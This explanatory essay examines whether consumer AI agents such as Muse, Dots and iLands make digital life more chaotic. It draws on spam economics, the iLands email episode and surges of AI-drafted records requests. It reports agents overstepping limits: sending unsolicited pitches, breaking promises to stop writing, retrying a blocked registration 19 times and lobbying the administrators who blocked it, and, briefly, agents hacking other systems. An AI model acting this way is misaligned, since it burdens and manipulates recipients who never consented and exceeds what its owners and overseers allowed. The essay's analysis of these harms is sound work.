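# Will AI agents make everyday digital life more chaotic?

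## The claim, the agents it concerns, and what "more chaotic" means

An AI agent is a system that uses tools, such as a web browser, an email account, a calendar or a payment card, to pursue a goal someone gave it. It is built on a language model, the kind of software behind ChatGPT. During 2026 several companies began to offer the public agents for errands such as booking travel, answering email, disputing bills and shopping. Some writers predicted that mass use would make everyday digital life more chaotic, with fuller inboxes, slower services and more errors to clean up. Others expect roughly the opposite. They disagree partly because there is little evidence, and partly because "chaotic" covers several problems that can get better or worse independently.

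### From chatbot to agent

A chatbot produces text. Someone who asks one how to lower an internet bill will get some arguments and perhaps a draft letter, but will still have to find the right address, sign in, send the letter and follow up. An agent does those things too. "A chatbot is something a user talks to," wrote Mithun MK in *Your AI agent will run your errands*, whereas an agent acts for the user.

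The internet bill example is worth following step by step because it is close to the companies' own examples. The steps combine functions that Meta's *Introducing Muse* (2026) lists for Muse, the company's personal agent.

A woman whose bill has gone up sends Muse a message, in its own app or through WhatsApp, asking it to get the old price back. The language model behind Muse breaks the request into steps and opens a browser. The browser runs on a virtual machine, a sealed-off computer in Meta's cloud that holds only her agent and her data. The model signs in to the provider's site with a password she has stored, which it can use but cannot read. It finds the bill, looks up what rival providers charge and drafts an email asking for a reduction. It then stops, because Meta designed Muse to check with the user before it sends an email or makes a purchase. A second program on the same machine,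 the Sentinel, must also approve anything that goes out to the internet. The woman reads the draft, approves it and closes the app. Muse keeps working and messages her when the provider answers or it needs another decision. A log lists everything it has done and plans to do.

She gave one instruction and one approval, and the agent did everything in between. Such an agent is semi-autonomous, meaning that it carries out several steps without a person approving each one, though a person set the goal and can stop it. The term covers agents with widely varying levels of supervision. Muse asks before it sends an email. Hobbyists run other agents on their own hardware, connect them to their messages and files and, as Mithun MK describes it, mostly leave them to work on their own.

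The newer agents also start work that nobody asked for that day. OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT* includes, among its everyday uses, an agent that notices that a television its owner bought a few weeks ago now costs $300 less, checks the shop's price-match policy and starts a refund request once the owner approves. This matters for the argument about volume because an agent with a standing assignment can find a reason to contact someone at any hour, while a chatbot writes only when someone types a question.

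The errand also involves the employee at the internet provider who has to read and answer the email. This employee is a recipient, meaning a person or organisation that has to deal with what an agent sends or does. Unlike the user, who chose to send the email, the recipient had no say. Most of the worry about chaos is about recipients.

### How agents reached the public in 2026

Early in the year, developers began using a free, open-source agent first called Clawdbot, then Moltbot and finally OpenClaw. People usually run it on their own computers, and it uses larger models such as ChatGPT or Claude to carry out tasks. Axios' *The bot population bomb* noted in February that this put it beyond the rules large companies set for their own products, which delighted developers and alarmed security specialists. OpenClaw's users tended to be comfortable with software. Danny John Kurian, for example,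 an IT consultant in Bengaluru profiled by Mithun MK, has one module that summarises his email and is building another to track the expiry dates of his groceries. OpenClaw's creator, Peter Steinberger, joined OpenAI in February, and the project moved to a foundation.

Muse was the first of these products to reach a mass public. Meta released it in the United States on September 8, free for most purposes and designed for people with no technical experience. On October 21 Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, told analysts that more than 10 million people in the US and Canada had set up a Muse agent and that a quarter of them used it daily, most often for shopping, as Osmonbekov reported in *Mark Zuckerberg says over 10 million people used Meta's Muse* (2026). The daily figure, some 2.5 million people, is more useful for guessing what recipients will feel, because setting up an account doesn't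 affect anyone else. Some weeks earlier, The Information's *Meta's Muse Tops 3 Million Weekly Users* had also counted active use rather than sign-ups, reporting from internal company data that more than 3 million people were giving Muse at least one instruction a week.

Muse has since launched in Japan, Britain and the European Union. *Meta Launches AI Agent 'Muse' in Japan* (2026), from the aggregator site AiSeek, dates the Japanese launch to October 23. Meta's *Meet Muse* (2026) announced the EU launch on December 7, which Faisal's *Meta Launches Its Muse AI Agent Across the EU* (2026) places two weeks after the British one. Anyone in the EU aged 18 or over can use the service.

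Instinct, an agent from a year-old San Francisco startup of the same name, has no app. Users text it, call it or forward it their email, and it has a computer in the cloud. At the start of October people still needed an invitation code to join, according to *个人Agent公司Instinct完成10亿美元C轮融资，估值100亿美元* (2026), a report by the Chinese business site Huxiu on an interview with the founder, Noah Shinn. Shinn said the number of users was growing by 10 to 11% a day, which doubles it every week, but he described the base as very small and gave no total. More telling, he said that 40% of users had given the agent a credit card three weeks after joining, as 龙 reported from the same interview in *用户日增速10%”！成立仅1年，“当红个人AI代理”Instinct估值已达100亿美元*.

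OpenAI launched its own agents, called Dots, in September for subscribers to the Pro version of ChatGPT, which costs $100 a month. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, told Ortiz (*Dots opens up*, 2026) that the release was limited because Dots need a great deal of computing power and because starting small would help the company learn how people use them. On December 2 OpenAI extended Dots to the $20 Plus plan worldwide and brought them to the European Economic Area, Britain and Switzerland for the first time. Users in the US can approve a Dot's purchases inside ChatGPT. Keverenge (2026) reports in *OpenAI brings its always-on Dots AI agents to ChatGPT Plus users worldwide* that Dots will soon have their own email addresses, so that users can copy them in on conversations with other people.

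By December 2026, an adult in the US, Canada, Japan, Britain or the EU could have an agent for free, and a ChatGPT subscriber almost anywhere could have one for $20 a month. Computing cost had been the main constraint, but it is easing. Forlini noted in *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse* (2026) that OpenAI's newest cheaper model costs about a seventh as much as the one it launched Dots on for harder everyday tasks. In February, Axios listed the expense and exhaustion of running many agents at once among the reasons to doubt that they would catch on. For a single household agent, at least, expense is no longer much of an obstacle.

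### The prediction and its opponents

That same Axios article made the broadest version of the pessimistic claim. It compared the spread of agents to the Cambrian explosion, the burst of new animal forms some 500 million years ago, and quoted the investor and engineer Rohit Krishnan's guess that serious use would soon mean a trillion agents. It forecast that "the information sphere will get swamped" because social platforms, review sites, marketplaces and service centres are all open to bots, and those not yet filled with spam and impostors eventually will be. It also expected careless users to give experimental agents enough freedom to erase personal data, exhaust budgets or carry out large transactions. Axios added that nobody knew whether agents would prove reliable and manageable enough to win the public's confidence. The ten million Muse accounts are a sign of public curiosity, but they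 are very little evidence that agents are reliable.

By September, Jason Koebler, a founder of the technology site 404 Media, was arguing that agents had already made the internet worse. He wrote *There's a 100% Chance AI Agents Are Already Ruining the Internet* (2026) during a week of public argument over whether AI might kill everyone, and deliberately set that question aside. His argument doesn't depend on whether agents reason or only imitate reasoning. He says they now have "enough power and permission to be extremely annoying" because people have connected them to their accounts, phones and bank cards. His best example is Kudzu, an agent running on somebody's laptop with orders to earn money. Kudzu had earned nothing, and its owner had spent $147.17 on computing, when it sent 404 Media a long email disputing an article and proposing itself as a story.

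Matt Muir's column in the British weekly The New World, *AI is going to become very, very annoying* (October 2026), followed a run of sales emails from agents on a service named iLands. Muir grants that the theory of a digital servant "sounds, objectively, great". His objection is the most useful of the three because it explains how agents would cause problems. Writing to somebody used to require knowing their address and giving some thought to what to say. Agents spare the sender that effort, but the recipient still has to deal with the message. They also lack the embarrassment that stops most people from sending a friend a daily reminder or telling their whole address book about a new hobby. Muir expects the loss of these restraints to clog existing systems, including public offices.

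Koebler and Muir are both technology journalists, and people promoting agents have an obvious reason to write to them. Koebler admits that journalists have been among the first and worst affected. Their inboxes show that this happens, but are a poor guide to how often it happens to people in other jobs.

The opposing view has two halves. One is that agents remove more hassle than they create. A good deal of the disorder in people's digital lives was there before any agent, in the form of forgotten subscriptions, unclaimed refunds, unread mail and forms that ask for the same information three times. Some of it is there because it pays. Shinn argues in the Huxiu interview that firms which earn money from their customers' inertia, for example through subscriptions people do not notice, will suffer once an agent can cancel on request. For users the gain can be quite undramatic. Neely (2026),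 in *Instinct invite*, wrote that the agent manages his inbox, books things and watches for whatever he would otherwise have to remember to check. (He is an early enthusiast, and his post came with an invitation link.)

The other half is that institutions adapt. Today agents mostly use websites and email designed for humans, which is slow for the agent and a nuisance for the other side. Meta is working with Shopify and Walmart on a standard, the Personal Agent Protocol, that would let a customer's agent deal directly and securely with a shop's agent. If that works, an extra enquiry would cost the shop a fraction of a cent in computing and take up no employee's time. Osmonbekov quotes Meta's finance chief, Susan Li, conceding that adoption "will likely be uneven", since many businesses do not want to give up their direct relationship with customers. Meta plans to charge businesses a fee on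 sales that Muse brings them, which gives it a financial reason to be optimistic about adoption.

Muir and Shinn describe the same change, in which an action that used to take effort no longer does. They disagree about whom that effort protected, and about how quickly and cheaply the people at the receiving end can adjust. A large retailer can build a channel for agents, but it is much less clear that a parish council or a two-person letting agency can.

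### Four problems under one word

Economists use "friction" to mean the time, money, effort or knowledge that an action requires, which limits how often people take it. A gym that accepts cancellations only by registered letter uses friction against its members. The nuisance of writing a letter also keeps most people from complaining to the council about a neighbour's wind chimes. Friction therefore protects companies from justified demands and recipients from trivial ones, and an agent that removes it removes both protections.

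An externality is a harm or benefit to people who did not choose the action that caused it. If a user asks for a table on Saturday and the agent writes to twenty restaurants, nineteen of them waste time replying. But an agent that promptly cancels a dental appointment its owner has forgotten helps someone on the waiting list by freeing the slot.

Congestion is delay or lost quality that arises when a service receives more requests than it can handle, as with a doctor's phone line at eight on a Monday morning. It can set in abruptly. A clerk who can answer 50 letters a day keeps up when 45 arrive daily. If that rises by about a fifth, to 55, the backlog grows by five letters a day, and after twenty working days it reaches a hundred, or two full days of work. Everyone who writes to that office then has to wait, including people who have never used an agent.

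With these terms in hand, "more chaotic" can mean four things, each of which somebody could count.

Unwanted volume is the number of messages, requests, bookings and applications that people receive but would rather not have received. Measuring it requires asking the recipients, because a raw count would include welcome ones, such as an enquiry to a restaurant from a diner who turns up.

Delay is the extra time people wait because agents have lengthened the queue. Many services already log waiting times, such as days to a decision or minutes on hold.

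Mistakes and side effects are failures within a task. An agent that books the wrong Saturday has made a mistake. A side effect is a change that the user neither asked for nor wanted, or that harms a third party, as when an agent told to tidy an inbox deletes the only copy of a lease. Measuring these failures starts with their rate per hundred tasks, but must also include how hard they are to repair, because a lost lease is harder to put right than ten misfiled newsletters.

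Loss of trust in what people receive is the hardest to measure. Muir imagines friends whose assistants remember birthdays for them. The greetings still arrive, but they no longer show that anyone remembered. In offices, the same loss would show up as fewer replies to sincere letters, more real mail in the spam folder, and more demands that people prove their identity or phone in person.

These four can move in opposite directions. At an office that uses its own software to answer agents, volume may triple while waiting times fall. Better agents may also produce more errors in total. If the error rate falls from 4% to 2% and people respond by delegating three times as many tasks, the number of errors rises by half.

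An overall verdict depends on the net burden, which is the time and money everyone spends because of agents, including recipients and supervising users, minus what agents save everyone. To take invented numbers for the internet bill, suppose the woman would otherwise have spent 40 minutes on the phone, the agent needs 5 minutes of her attention, and the provider's employee spends 12 minutes on the case either way. The net burden is then minus 35 minutes. If she would never have bothered to complain without the agent, her 5 minutes and the employee's 12 are both additional, and the net burden is plus 17. With these figures, agents become a burden overall once about two thirds of their errands are ones that nobody would otherwise have run. The share of errands that are new therefore matters as much as the total number.

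Her lower bill doesn't change the total, since her gain is the provider's loss. This is a limitation of the measure, because many people would think it good for customers to keep money that a company had been getting through their inertia. A total near zero can also hide one group that gains a great deal and another, perhaps a small office, that is overwhelmed. The comparison must be with the same year without agents, when people would still have received spam and waited on hold.

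The question here concerns ordinary use of agents and its by-products, where nobody need intend any harm. That excludes two similar problems. The first is deliberate crime. Axios forecasts attacks on computer systems in the same passage as careless users, but a thief with an agent is a problem for the police and security engineers. The second is agents escaping from a company's test environment. Koebler mentions OpenAI agents that hacked other organisations' systems, but they were not running an errand for a user.

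The other is AI-made content that people passively consume, such as generated videos in a social feed. It may be tiresome, but nobody has to answer it. One of Koebler's correspondents, an agent that claims to run a record label whose artists are all AI, illustrates the difference. The album is AI-made content that anyone can decline to play. But the agent also sent a journalist an unsolicited email asking for attention to the album, and someone has to open that email or build a filter to catch it.

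The boundary is less clear between agents and chatbots that people use to draft things they then send themselves. Muir writes that government departments have noticed more freedom-of-information requests, but he dates the rise to the arrival of AI in general, and people sending requests drafted with chatbots could account for much of it. Such cases are evidence of how easier writing affects recipients, but they do not measure the effect of agents, which also remove the effort of finding the address, pressing send and following up.

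## Unsolicited messages when sending costs almost nothing

Email let strangers write to millions of people for next to nothing long before there were agents, so the worry about unwanted volume can draw on research into spam. The core of it fits in one line. Someone who writes to strangers in the hope of a sale gains from sending one more message as long as

p × v > c

Here p is the chance of a paying reply, v is what that reply is worth to the sender, and c is the cost of sending one message. The recipient also spends time, r, reading the message and deciding what to do with it. The formula omits r because it is an externality, which the sender does not bear.

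The cost of sending a message, c, strongly affects how much time recipients lose for each sale. In a made-up example, a sale is worth $20 and everyone's time is worth $30 an hour. A person who spends one minute on each message uses $0.50 of time and needs one sale per 40 messages to break even. Software that sends a message for $0.002 needs only one per 10,000. Each recipient loses ten seconds either way, worth about 8 cents. At break-even, each sale therefore uses a little over $3 of recipients' time when a person sends the messages and more than $800 when software does.

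If senders had to pay for the time they took up, they would stop sending when the reply rate fell below about one in 235. Mail with a reply rate between one in 10,000 and one in 235 is profitable for the sender but costs other people more than the sender earns. The model is crude. It ignores the buyer's gains, assumes that everybody opens the message, and holds the reply rate p fixed, although people with fuller inboxes answer fewer strangers, including some they would have liked to hear from.

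Real spam ran on much smaller numbers. For *Spamalytics* (2008), Chris Kanich and colleagues took control of part of a network of hijacked computers and tracked nearly 350 million emails advertising an online pharmacy. In 26 days, 28 people tried to buy something, for about $2,700 in all. That is less than a thousandth of a cent per email, so such a campaign makes sense only for someone who can send even more cheaply than that. Four years later the economists Justin Rao and David Reiley estimated in *The Economics of Spam* (2012) that spam cost American businesses and consumers almost $20 billion a year, while spammers and the merchants they advertised took in about $200 million worldwide. Spam therefore cost other people roughly $100 for each dollar it earned. (In the invented example the ratio is about 40.)

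### What agents add to bulk mail

Earlier spammers kept costs low by sending everyone the same text, which made it easy for people to dismiss at a glance and for filters to learn to recognise. Koebler noted in *AI Agent Platform Reinvents Spam, Floods Inboxes Worldwide* (2026) that email providers had largely solved the problem.

An agent can read about each recipient before it writes. In *When the Senders Are Machines*, the developer Jonas Kgomo describes an email he received on September 8, signed by Christopher, which introduced itself as an AI analyst. Christopher had found Kgomo's publishing tool, Caveat, on the programmers' forum Hacker News. It argued that Caveat's real rival was Ghost, another tool for people who want to host their own publication, rather than the newsletter company Substack, and offered a memo of two or three pages on how to compete. The point was reasonable. Kgomo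 could have discarded a generic pitch after half a sentence, but a plausible criticism of one's own work takes some thought to reject. Personal detail therefore raises r as well as p. If the recipient takes a minute to consider such a message, their cost rises from 8 cents to 50.

Agents can also keep trying after they are ignored or refused. *ИИ-агенты вышли искать работу и первым делом сломали электронную почту* (Antipov, 2026), an article for a Russian security site, reports that some agents promised not to write again without a reply and then repeated their offer. On Mastodon, a social network where volunteers run many of the servers, one agent tried 19 times to register an account. Administrators who blocked such attempts then got personal letters asking them to reconsider.

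The oddest change is that an agent may choose the recipient itself. A bulk spammer buys or steals a list of addresses and decides to use it, but an agent's owner may only have told it to earn money, leaving the software to work out whom to ask. Many agents can independently make the same sensible choice. Kgomo cites Spamhaus, an organisation that tracks spam, which defines it as email that is both unsolicited and sent in bulk. If forty agents each write one tailored email to the same professor, the professor receives forty unsolicited emails that don't meet this definition, because no agent sent mail in bulk.

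### The iLands case

Something very similar happened in September. On July 27, a startup called PawLogic had released iLands, an app in which people create AI agents with names, pictures and lasting memories. PawLogic's press release, *iLands launches* (2026), described an economy in which the agents work for people and each other, choose their own jobs "free from constant oversight" and keep what they earn. An agent that runs out of money goes dormant.

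The founder, Kaixin Tang, explained the finances in a statement that the freelance writer Ernie Smith (2026) shared on September 10. iLands uses tokens as money, and 1,000 tokens buy about a dollar's worth of computing. New agents start with between 3,000 and 10,000 tokens and spend an average of 230 a day, or about 23 cents. At that rate, an agent that earns nothing runs out in two to six weeks unless somebody adds to its balance. Tang said that PawLogic was covering much of the cost.

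These figures give a rough idea of c. An agent that spent its whole daily budget on five emails would pay just under 5 cents for each. At the $25 or so that many agents were asking, it would break even with one sale in about 540 emails. The cost per email is over 20 times that in the invented example and far more than the pharmacy spammers could have afforded. But it is about a tenth of the cost of a minute of a person's time, and an email like Christopher's would take a person much longer than a minute.

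An agent like this runs in a loop. A controlling program gives the language model its instructions, lets it propose an action, carries out the action, shows it the result and starts again, as *Dan, stop encouraging it* (Things That Caught My Attention, 2026) explains for lay readers. On iLands, the balance determines how long the loop may run.

*An “AI Agent” is begging us to buy their D&D module* (Codega, 2026) traces one agent's activity through its log on the platform. The agent, Valdris, was created by a user called Maltrix and had produced a five-page Dungeons & Dragons adventure, apparently for sale at 2,500 tokens, or $2.50. On September 11, Valdris emailed the games site Rascal News to ask for an announcement. The next day it checked the guidelines of another site, EN World, found that they ruled out AI-generated work, and didn't write. On September 15 it looked up contact details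 for three more outlets. On September 16, someone at Rascal who hadn't realised that Valdris was software wrote back to refuse, and Valdris recorded the refusal in its memory. If that reply took five minutes, the labour cost $2.50 at $30 an hour, which equals the adventure's apparent price.

Other recipients got far more than one email. Smith got over a dozen in three days, most of them offering research for about $25, according to Tedium's *The Worst Spam Emails* (2026). Jeff Sebo, a New York University professor who studies whether AI systems could be conscious, told Koebler he got about 40 in the week after September 9, sometimes two within half an hour. Nearly all began by mentioning his research. Some only asked questions, but most asked for a donation or paid work. The technology site Futurism received a little over a dozen in six weeks, Tangermann reported in *AI Has Learned to Panhandle*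 (2026). One came from an agent called Yun, whose profile picture resembles a child. Yun wrote that it had received no orders in 26 days and that looking for work was "a survival mechanic".

Counts like these are hard to compare. The iLands agent favour_ilands pointed this out in October in *I checked the "AI agents are spamming inboxes" story at the source*, after finding three figures in Smith's article that covered three hours, two days and three days. The figures don't contradict each other, but they don't establish a rate.

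The number of agents is better documented, although only by the company. Tang said there were more than 27,000. By September 16 the website showed over 70,000, as Antipov noted, and on October 23 iLands reported 77,508, of which 5,210 had posted or otherwise acted on X. These totals include agents in a low-power mode, and no published figure shows how many of the agents send email or how much they send.

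The forty emails came from at most forty agents, so fewer than one in 1,700 of those active that week had to write to Sebo. An agent that looks for someone interested in the fate of AI agents will quickly find a professor who has written about it. Limiting each agent to one email a week would hardly have reduced the number Sebo received, because the emails came from many different agents.

Tang publicly apologised to Sebo, writing that a review had found "no platform directive or human orchestration behind these emails". When Cameron Berg, an AI researcher, complained of a manipulative message, Tang replied that neither iLands nor any human had told the agent whom to target or how to frame the message, as Tangermann also reported. This may well be true, but it is a weaker defence than it sounds, because PawLogic gave its agents email, a balance that runs down and a rule that they go dormant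 when it reaches zero. Those conditions were enough to lead to emails to Sebo without anyone naming him as a target. Tang seemed to accept part of this in another reply, which favour_ilands quotes: "Agent autonomy is no excuse for burdening someone else's inbox."

Smith had complained that the emails broke CAN-SPAM, the American law on commercial email, and by September 14 they carried an unsubscribe link. Recipients could use it to block either that email's sender or all email from iLands. Tang said the company was also reviewing limits on how often agents write, a way to make them stop when a person asks, and "cross-agent deduplication", a check that keeps several agents from approaching the same person. That check matters most for someone in Sebo's position.

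Three months later, several emails were still arriving every day, Koebler (2026) reported on December 8 in *Viral AI Agents Are Obsessed With Explaining How Bad They Are*. Koebler had deliberately not unsubscribed, so this is not evidence that the unsubscribe link fails. It does suggest that whatever other limits PawLogic has adopted still allow a steady stream of unsolicited pitches to one person. Four days earlier, in *AI agents tried to assign me reporting tasks*, the Dublin reporter Neylon (2026) had described being approached too, so by then the agents were also contacting local reporters.

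### Whether spam that earns nothing will starve

There is an obvious reason to expect the problem to cure itself. If p is close to zero, then p × v is smaller than c even when c is tiny, and senders lose money until they stop. Kudzu, the agent whose owner had spent $147.17 on computing for no income at all, fits this exactly. In its email to 404 Media it explained that six markets had priced its labour at zero, because other software with better distribution already did everything it could do, for free. (The figures are the agent's own.)

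The iLands agents seem to be doing little better. Most of the recent emails to Koebler are about failure. One agent wanted $600 for the story of how it worked a news beat for 78 days and earned nothing. Another had found 24 agents' shops with no sales, and a third had received one order, from the person who created it. The iLands website lists some successes. An agent called Miya, a singer, licensed two songs for $100, another agent's novel found its first paying reader, and an agent called Pip got a paid commission from the philosopher Henry Shevlin after writing to ask for work. Pip's case shows that a careful letter to the right person can succeed. But the company chose these examples from more than 77,000 agents, and finding a first paying reader is a small success.

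Very few people want to buy what these agents sell, but the objection's conclusion doesn't follow from that. It treats v as the income from sales, and several people are paying for these emails for other reasons.

Owners are one group that may keep unprofitable agents running. At 23 cents a day, an agent costs about $7 a month, similar to an ordinary subscription, and plenty of people pay that for something they enjoy. An agent that has worked for 78 days without a sale has probably used up its starting balance, so somebody has presumably topped it up. According to one of the emails Koebler quotes, every token its agent ever received had come from its owner. *Petition for Meaningful Changes to iLands*, an online petition in the name of the platform's users and agents, asks the company to make it easier for agents to stay active when they cannot support themselves, and to stop judging an agent's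 value only by the money it can spend. People who write that way about their agents are unlikely to switch them off for failing to make a profit.

An email that nobody answers is useless to the agent that sent it but may still give PawLogic useful data. The company's press release sets out plans to use records of what agents try, and what results, to train the models behind them and eventually to build a simulation of how societies of agents behave. The company can also bring agents back online after they run out of money. Tang did this for several users' agents after looking up the platform's dealings with Koebler while the journalist was working on the December article.

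AI agents can send unsolicited messages even when there is no money to be made. Willison describes an earlier case in which an agent in the AI Village, a project that publishes its agents' conversations online, sent the programmer Rob Pike a long, effusive letter thanking him for his career's work. Because the agent wasn't selling anything, a lack of sales would not have stopped it.

Costs are also falling, so owners can afford to keep unsuccessful agents running longer. OpenAI's newest cheaper model costs a seventh as much to run as the one it first used for Dots. If Kudzu's costs had been reduced by the same proportion, its entire unsuccessful run would have cost $21, and one sale at the price many iLands agents ask would have made it profitable. New agents can also replace those that fail. Each new iLands agent starts with enough tokens for at least two weeks of average activity, so a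 platform that keeps attracting users can produce a steady supply of pitches even if every agent eventually goes dormant.

The objection may still be partly right. The number of iLands agents more than doubled between Tang's statement and mid-September but grew by only about a tenth in the next five weeks, as one would expect if the novelty were wearing off or owners were letting their agents lapse. A company also can't pay much of its users' computing bill forever without some other income. But a lack of sales seems unlikely to end the emails quickly, as it would a shop. Spam of this kind depends on how long owners and companies find it interesting, which is harder to predict than profit.

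### Whose inboxes these are

Nearly everything known about iLands comes from journalists and academics, who probably get more email than most people. Journalists work for organisations that buy articles, fact-checks and research, which were most of what the agents were selling. Professor Sebo's field gave any agent with questions about its own existence a reason to write.

A second bias works the other way. Journalists can publish their complaints, and professors with a following on X can get an apology from the founder within days, but few people would hear about it if agents were also writing to plumbers. There are some signs of a wider spread. Koebler lists lawyers among the recipients. Kgomo recounts that the founder of DB Pro, a small software company, posted on Hacker News in August and heard from two agents, one from iLands and one acting for a different business. Like the journalists,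 these people have a public address and some public trace of what they are working on, as do many small shops, landlords, clubs and parish councillors. Kgomo cautions that a handful of emails cannot show how many people agents contacted, or how many of them minded. That would require delivery records covering a fixed period, and PawLogic hasn't published any.

Most private individuals are harder for a stranger's agent to find. They are more likely to hear from the agents of people they know or have done business with, and those agents will mostly be products such as Muse or Dots. The comparison with iLands is weakest here because Muse waits for its user's approval. If the user takes ten seconds to read the draft, then at $30 an hour the approval costs 8 cents, about the same as the recipient's ten seconds. For a $20 sale, the break-even rate rises back from one in 10,000 to about one in 235.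 Requiring approval therefore restores much of the sending cost that the agent removed, but only while people read what they approve, and someone who asks for the same kind of message every week has good reason to want to skip that step.

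## Surges of requests to public bodies and courts

Public bodies often cannot delete an AI-written message after one line, as a journalist can with a pitch from an iLands agent. In *Freedom of Information (FOI) and Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), which oversees the right to public records in most of the UK, tells authorities that they must respond to a valid request even if a chatbot wrote it and misquoted the law. US federal courts cannot refuse cases just because too many have arrived. The German judges' association NRV (2026) pointed out in June that courts there also have to examine AI-written arguments carefully.

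Public bodies can meet duties like these as long as most people don't use them. Schmitz, Hammond and Chan note in *Characterizing Agentic Flooding of Government Services* (2026) that many public services run close to capacity, and that Britain's Department for Work and Pensions bases its benefit budgets on how many eligible people have claimed in the past. Governments rarely had to ration these services openly, because the difficulty of applying kept the number of applicants down.

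### Why people didn't apply

Researchers call this difficulty administrative burden and divide it into learning, compliance and psychological costs. If a German benefit office wrongly cuts a man's rent allowance, his learning costs are working out what the letter means, whether he can object and whether he has a case. His compliance costs are writing the objection, finding the tenancy agreement, getting through the office's website and meeting the deadline. His psychological costs include dreading the next letter and having to explain his situation again to each new person on the phone.

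A chatbot can already explain the letter, compare the man's circumstances with the rules and draft an objection. An agent could also find the tenancy agreement among his files, submit everything, keep track of the deadline and chase the office for a reply. It could check every month for benefits he has never heard of.

The spammer's inequality from the previous section also applies here. A person has reason to file when p × v > c, where p is now the chance of success, v is what the claim is worth and c is the cost of the person's own effort. Say the allowance is worth €300 and objecting takes the man six hours, which he values at €15 each. He has reason to object only if his chance of success is above 30%. If a chatbot cuts the work to one hour, that threshold falls to 5%. Everyone who files only because of the chatbot then has a chance between 5% and 30%, which is lower than that of the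 people who would have filed anyway, so the success rate should fall.

That conclusion depends on the work taking everyone six hours. Someone who is ill or reads German badly might need thirty hours, and would then rationally give up on a claim that was certain to succeed. If a chatbot saves this person most of the work, they can file a very strong claim. The success rate of the additional claims therefore gives some indication of which people the difficulty had kept from filing.

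Demand has risen before when contact with government became easier. Schmitz and colleagues cite an app for reporting problems to the city of Boston, which increased reports by 33%.

### Eighty-four surges

"Agentic flooding" means that AI agents cause a surge in the number or complexity of requests to a government service, substantially straining it. The flooding is "quantitative" when the number of requests rises and "qualitative" when requests become longer or more complicated. The distinction matters because a limit of one request per person per month does not prevent someone from submitting a 60-page request.

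To find examples, the researchers had a language model with web search list government services in 12 countries and 13 areas of government, such as benefits, tax and transport. The model listed 2,288 services and researched nearly all of them, and one of the researchers reviewed the results. A service stayed in the dataset only if there was a specific, plausible way for AI to reduce the effort of using it and evidence that demand had changed as expected. A government body or a reputable outside source, such as an established newspaper, also had to have publicly attributed the change to AI.

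Just 84 cases, under 4%, passed. Officials blamed AI in 58 of them (69%), and only outside sources did so in the other 26. Complaints about the complexity of requests were more common, appearing in 90% of cases, compared with 60% for the number of requests. Half of the cases involved both. Some letters to German social courts were over 4,000 pages long.

In 87% of cases, the mechanism was legally sophisticated text that had become easy to produce. People had a chatbot write the text and did the remaining steps themselves. The paper counts ordinary chatbots that can search the web as agents, and it found no clear sign yet of agents working through government websites on their own. Nearly all the evidence in this section is therefore about the effects of easier writing. Chatbots have barely affected services that rely on short online forms, but those services could be exposed to surges for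 the first time once agents handle the remaining steps.

Another possibility is that this has already begun and nobody has noticed. A clerk can recognise a chatbot's prose in a long letter, but a short form looks the same whether a person or an AI agent filled it in.

Schmitz and colleagues judge the strain moderate so far. They found overworked staff and calls for bigger budgets, but less disruption than earlier mass-comment campaigns caused. The more serious cases were court claims and objections to property valuations, where success is worth money or the law requires the service to do a lot of work on each submission.

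The dataset doesn't establish how common flooding is or how much of any surge AI caused. Only 25 of the 84 cases have figures on volume over time, and some of those figures were rising before ChatGPT came out in November 2022. The dataset includes only cases where someone blamed AI, which probably excluded many real cases and may have let in some false ones.

Even so, the researchers argue that anyone who doubts the general pattern must explain why so many separate bodies in different countries would make the same mistake. This argument is weaker than it may appear, because they included a case only if somebody had blamed AI, which guaranteed agreement on that point. Officials also read the same news, and AI is a more comfortable explanation for a backlog than their own errors or a shortage of staff. The individual cases are better evidence, because one can examine other possible causes in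 each.

### Requests for public records

Scotland has its own information commissioner, David Hamilton, and some of the best data in Britain on freedom of information requests. Its public bodies received 111,241 requests in 2025–26, 13% more than the year before, according to the Scottish Information Commissioner's *Commissioner warns of FOI risk following 83% rise in appeals*. Appeals to the commissioner from people dissatisfied with the response rose from 593 to 1,084.

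Hamilton does blame AI for this, though not for all of it. He called its role "perhaps the most significant impact", and said that single requesters were using it to lodge several appeals each. In one three-month period his office found that 34% of appeals were machine-generated. But he also pointed to two much-publicised cases, one of them about the investigation of the former first minister Nicola Sturgeon, and to growing public awareness of the law. (He was asking for more money at the time.)

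If 34% of appeals had been machine-generated throughout the year, and nobody would have made any of them without AI, AI would account for 369 of the 491 additional appeals. Even on those generous assumptions, about a quarter of the rise has some other cause, unless many AI-written appeals went undetected. Hamilton's office closed 891 cases, 14% more than the year before, but still 193 fewer than it received.

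For the bodies that answer the original requests, the length of requests may be a bigger problem than their number. Staff have told the ICO that AI-written requests can be long and repetitive and ask for more than usual. They also said that some requesters use AI to answer follow-up questions, which produces more long emails. Hamilton says AI tools often suggest adding information that the person may not want. Officials can then spend hours searching for documents that nobody wanted. The ICO says only that AI "may explain" why many authorities received more requests in 2025.

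In the United States, companies send many of the public records requests. Newsroom America's *MIT Technology Review Reports AI Is Flooding Public Records Offices With Requests* (2026) summarizes the magazine's November investigation, which found that two data firms, SmartProcure and Pursuit, each send around 180,000 requests a year. A third, NationGraph, claims to send about 10,000 a day, which would be over 3.6 million a year, more than twice what all federal agencies received last year. In Panton, Vermont, a town of 660 people, the clerk Kyle Rowe used to hear from SmartProcure about once a year. SmartProcure then began writing once a quarter, and later other companies began writing every month or more often.

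Data brokers were doing this decades before ChatGPT. AI has mainly made the records more valuable, raising v in the inequality, because software can now turn thousands of towns' purchasing files into sales leads for businesses that want government customers. When a chatbot makes it easier for a resident to ask about a planning decision, it lowers c instead. The two problems call for different remedies.

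Individuals are using AI as well. David Cuillier, a University of Florida researcher, concluded that AI had written some or all of at least 29% of the requests the US Department of Education received in July, up from almost none before 2025. Most local figures don't separate individuals' requests from those of data firms. Ann Arbor, Michigan, got 581 requests in 2021 and 937 last year, but it is unclear how many of the extra 356 came from data firms.

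AI-drafted requests are arriving at offices that had already fallen badly behind. According to Cuillier's figures in the Washington Examiner's *Artificial intelligence and the new era of government transparency*, the federal backlog of Freedom of Information Act (FOIA) requests grew from 69,000 in 2010 to nearly 270,000 in 2024, while the share granted in full fell from 38% to 12%. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Pacing FOIA's Frontier* reports that the backlog reached a record in the 2025 fiscal year, and that a simple request to the Department of Education took 171 days on average. The Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, deliberately added to the pressure by filing thousands of requests in 2024, at times several a minute, according to the CJR's *Too Many FOIA Requests, Too Little Transparency*.

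### German social courts

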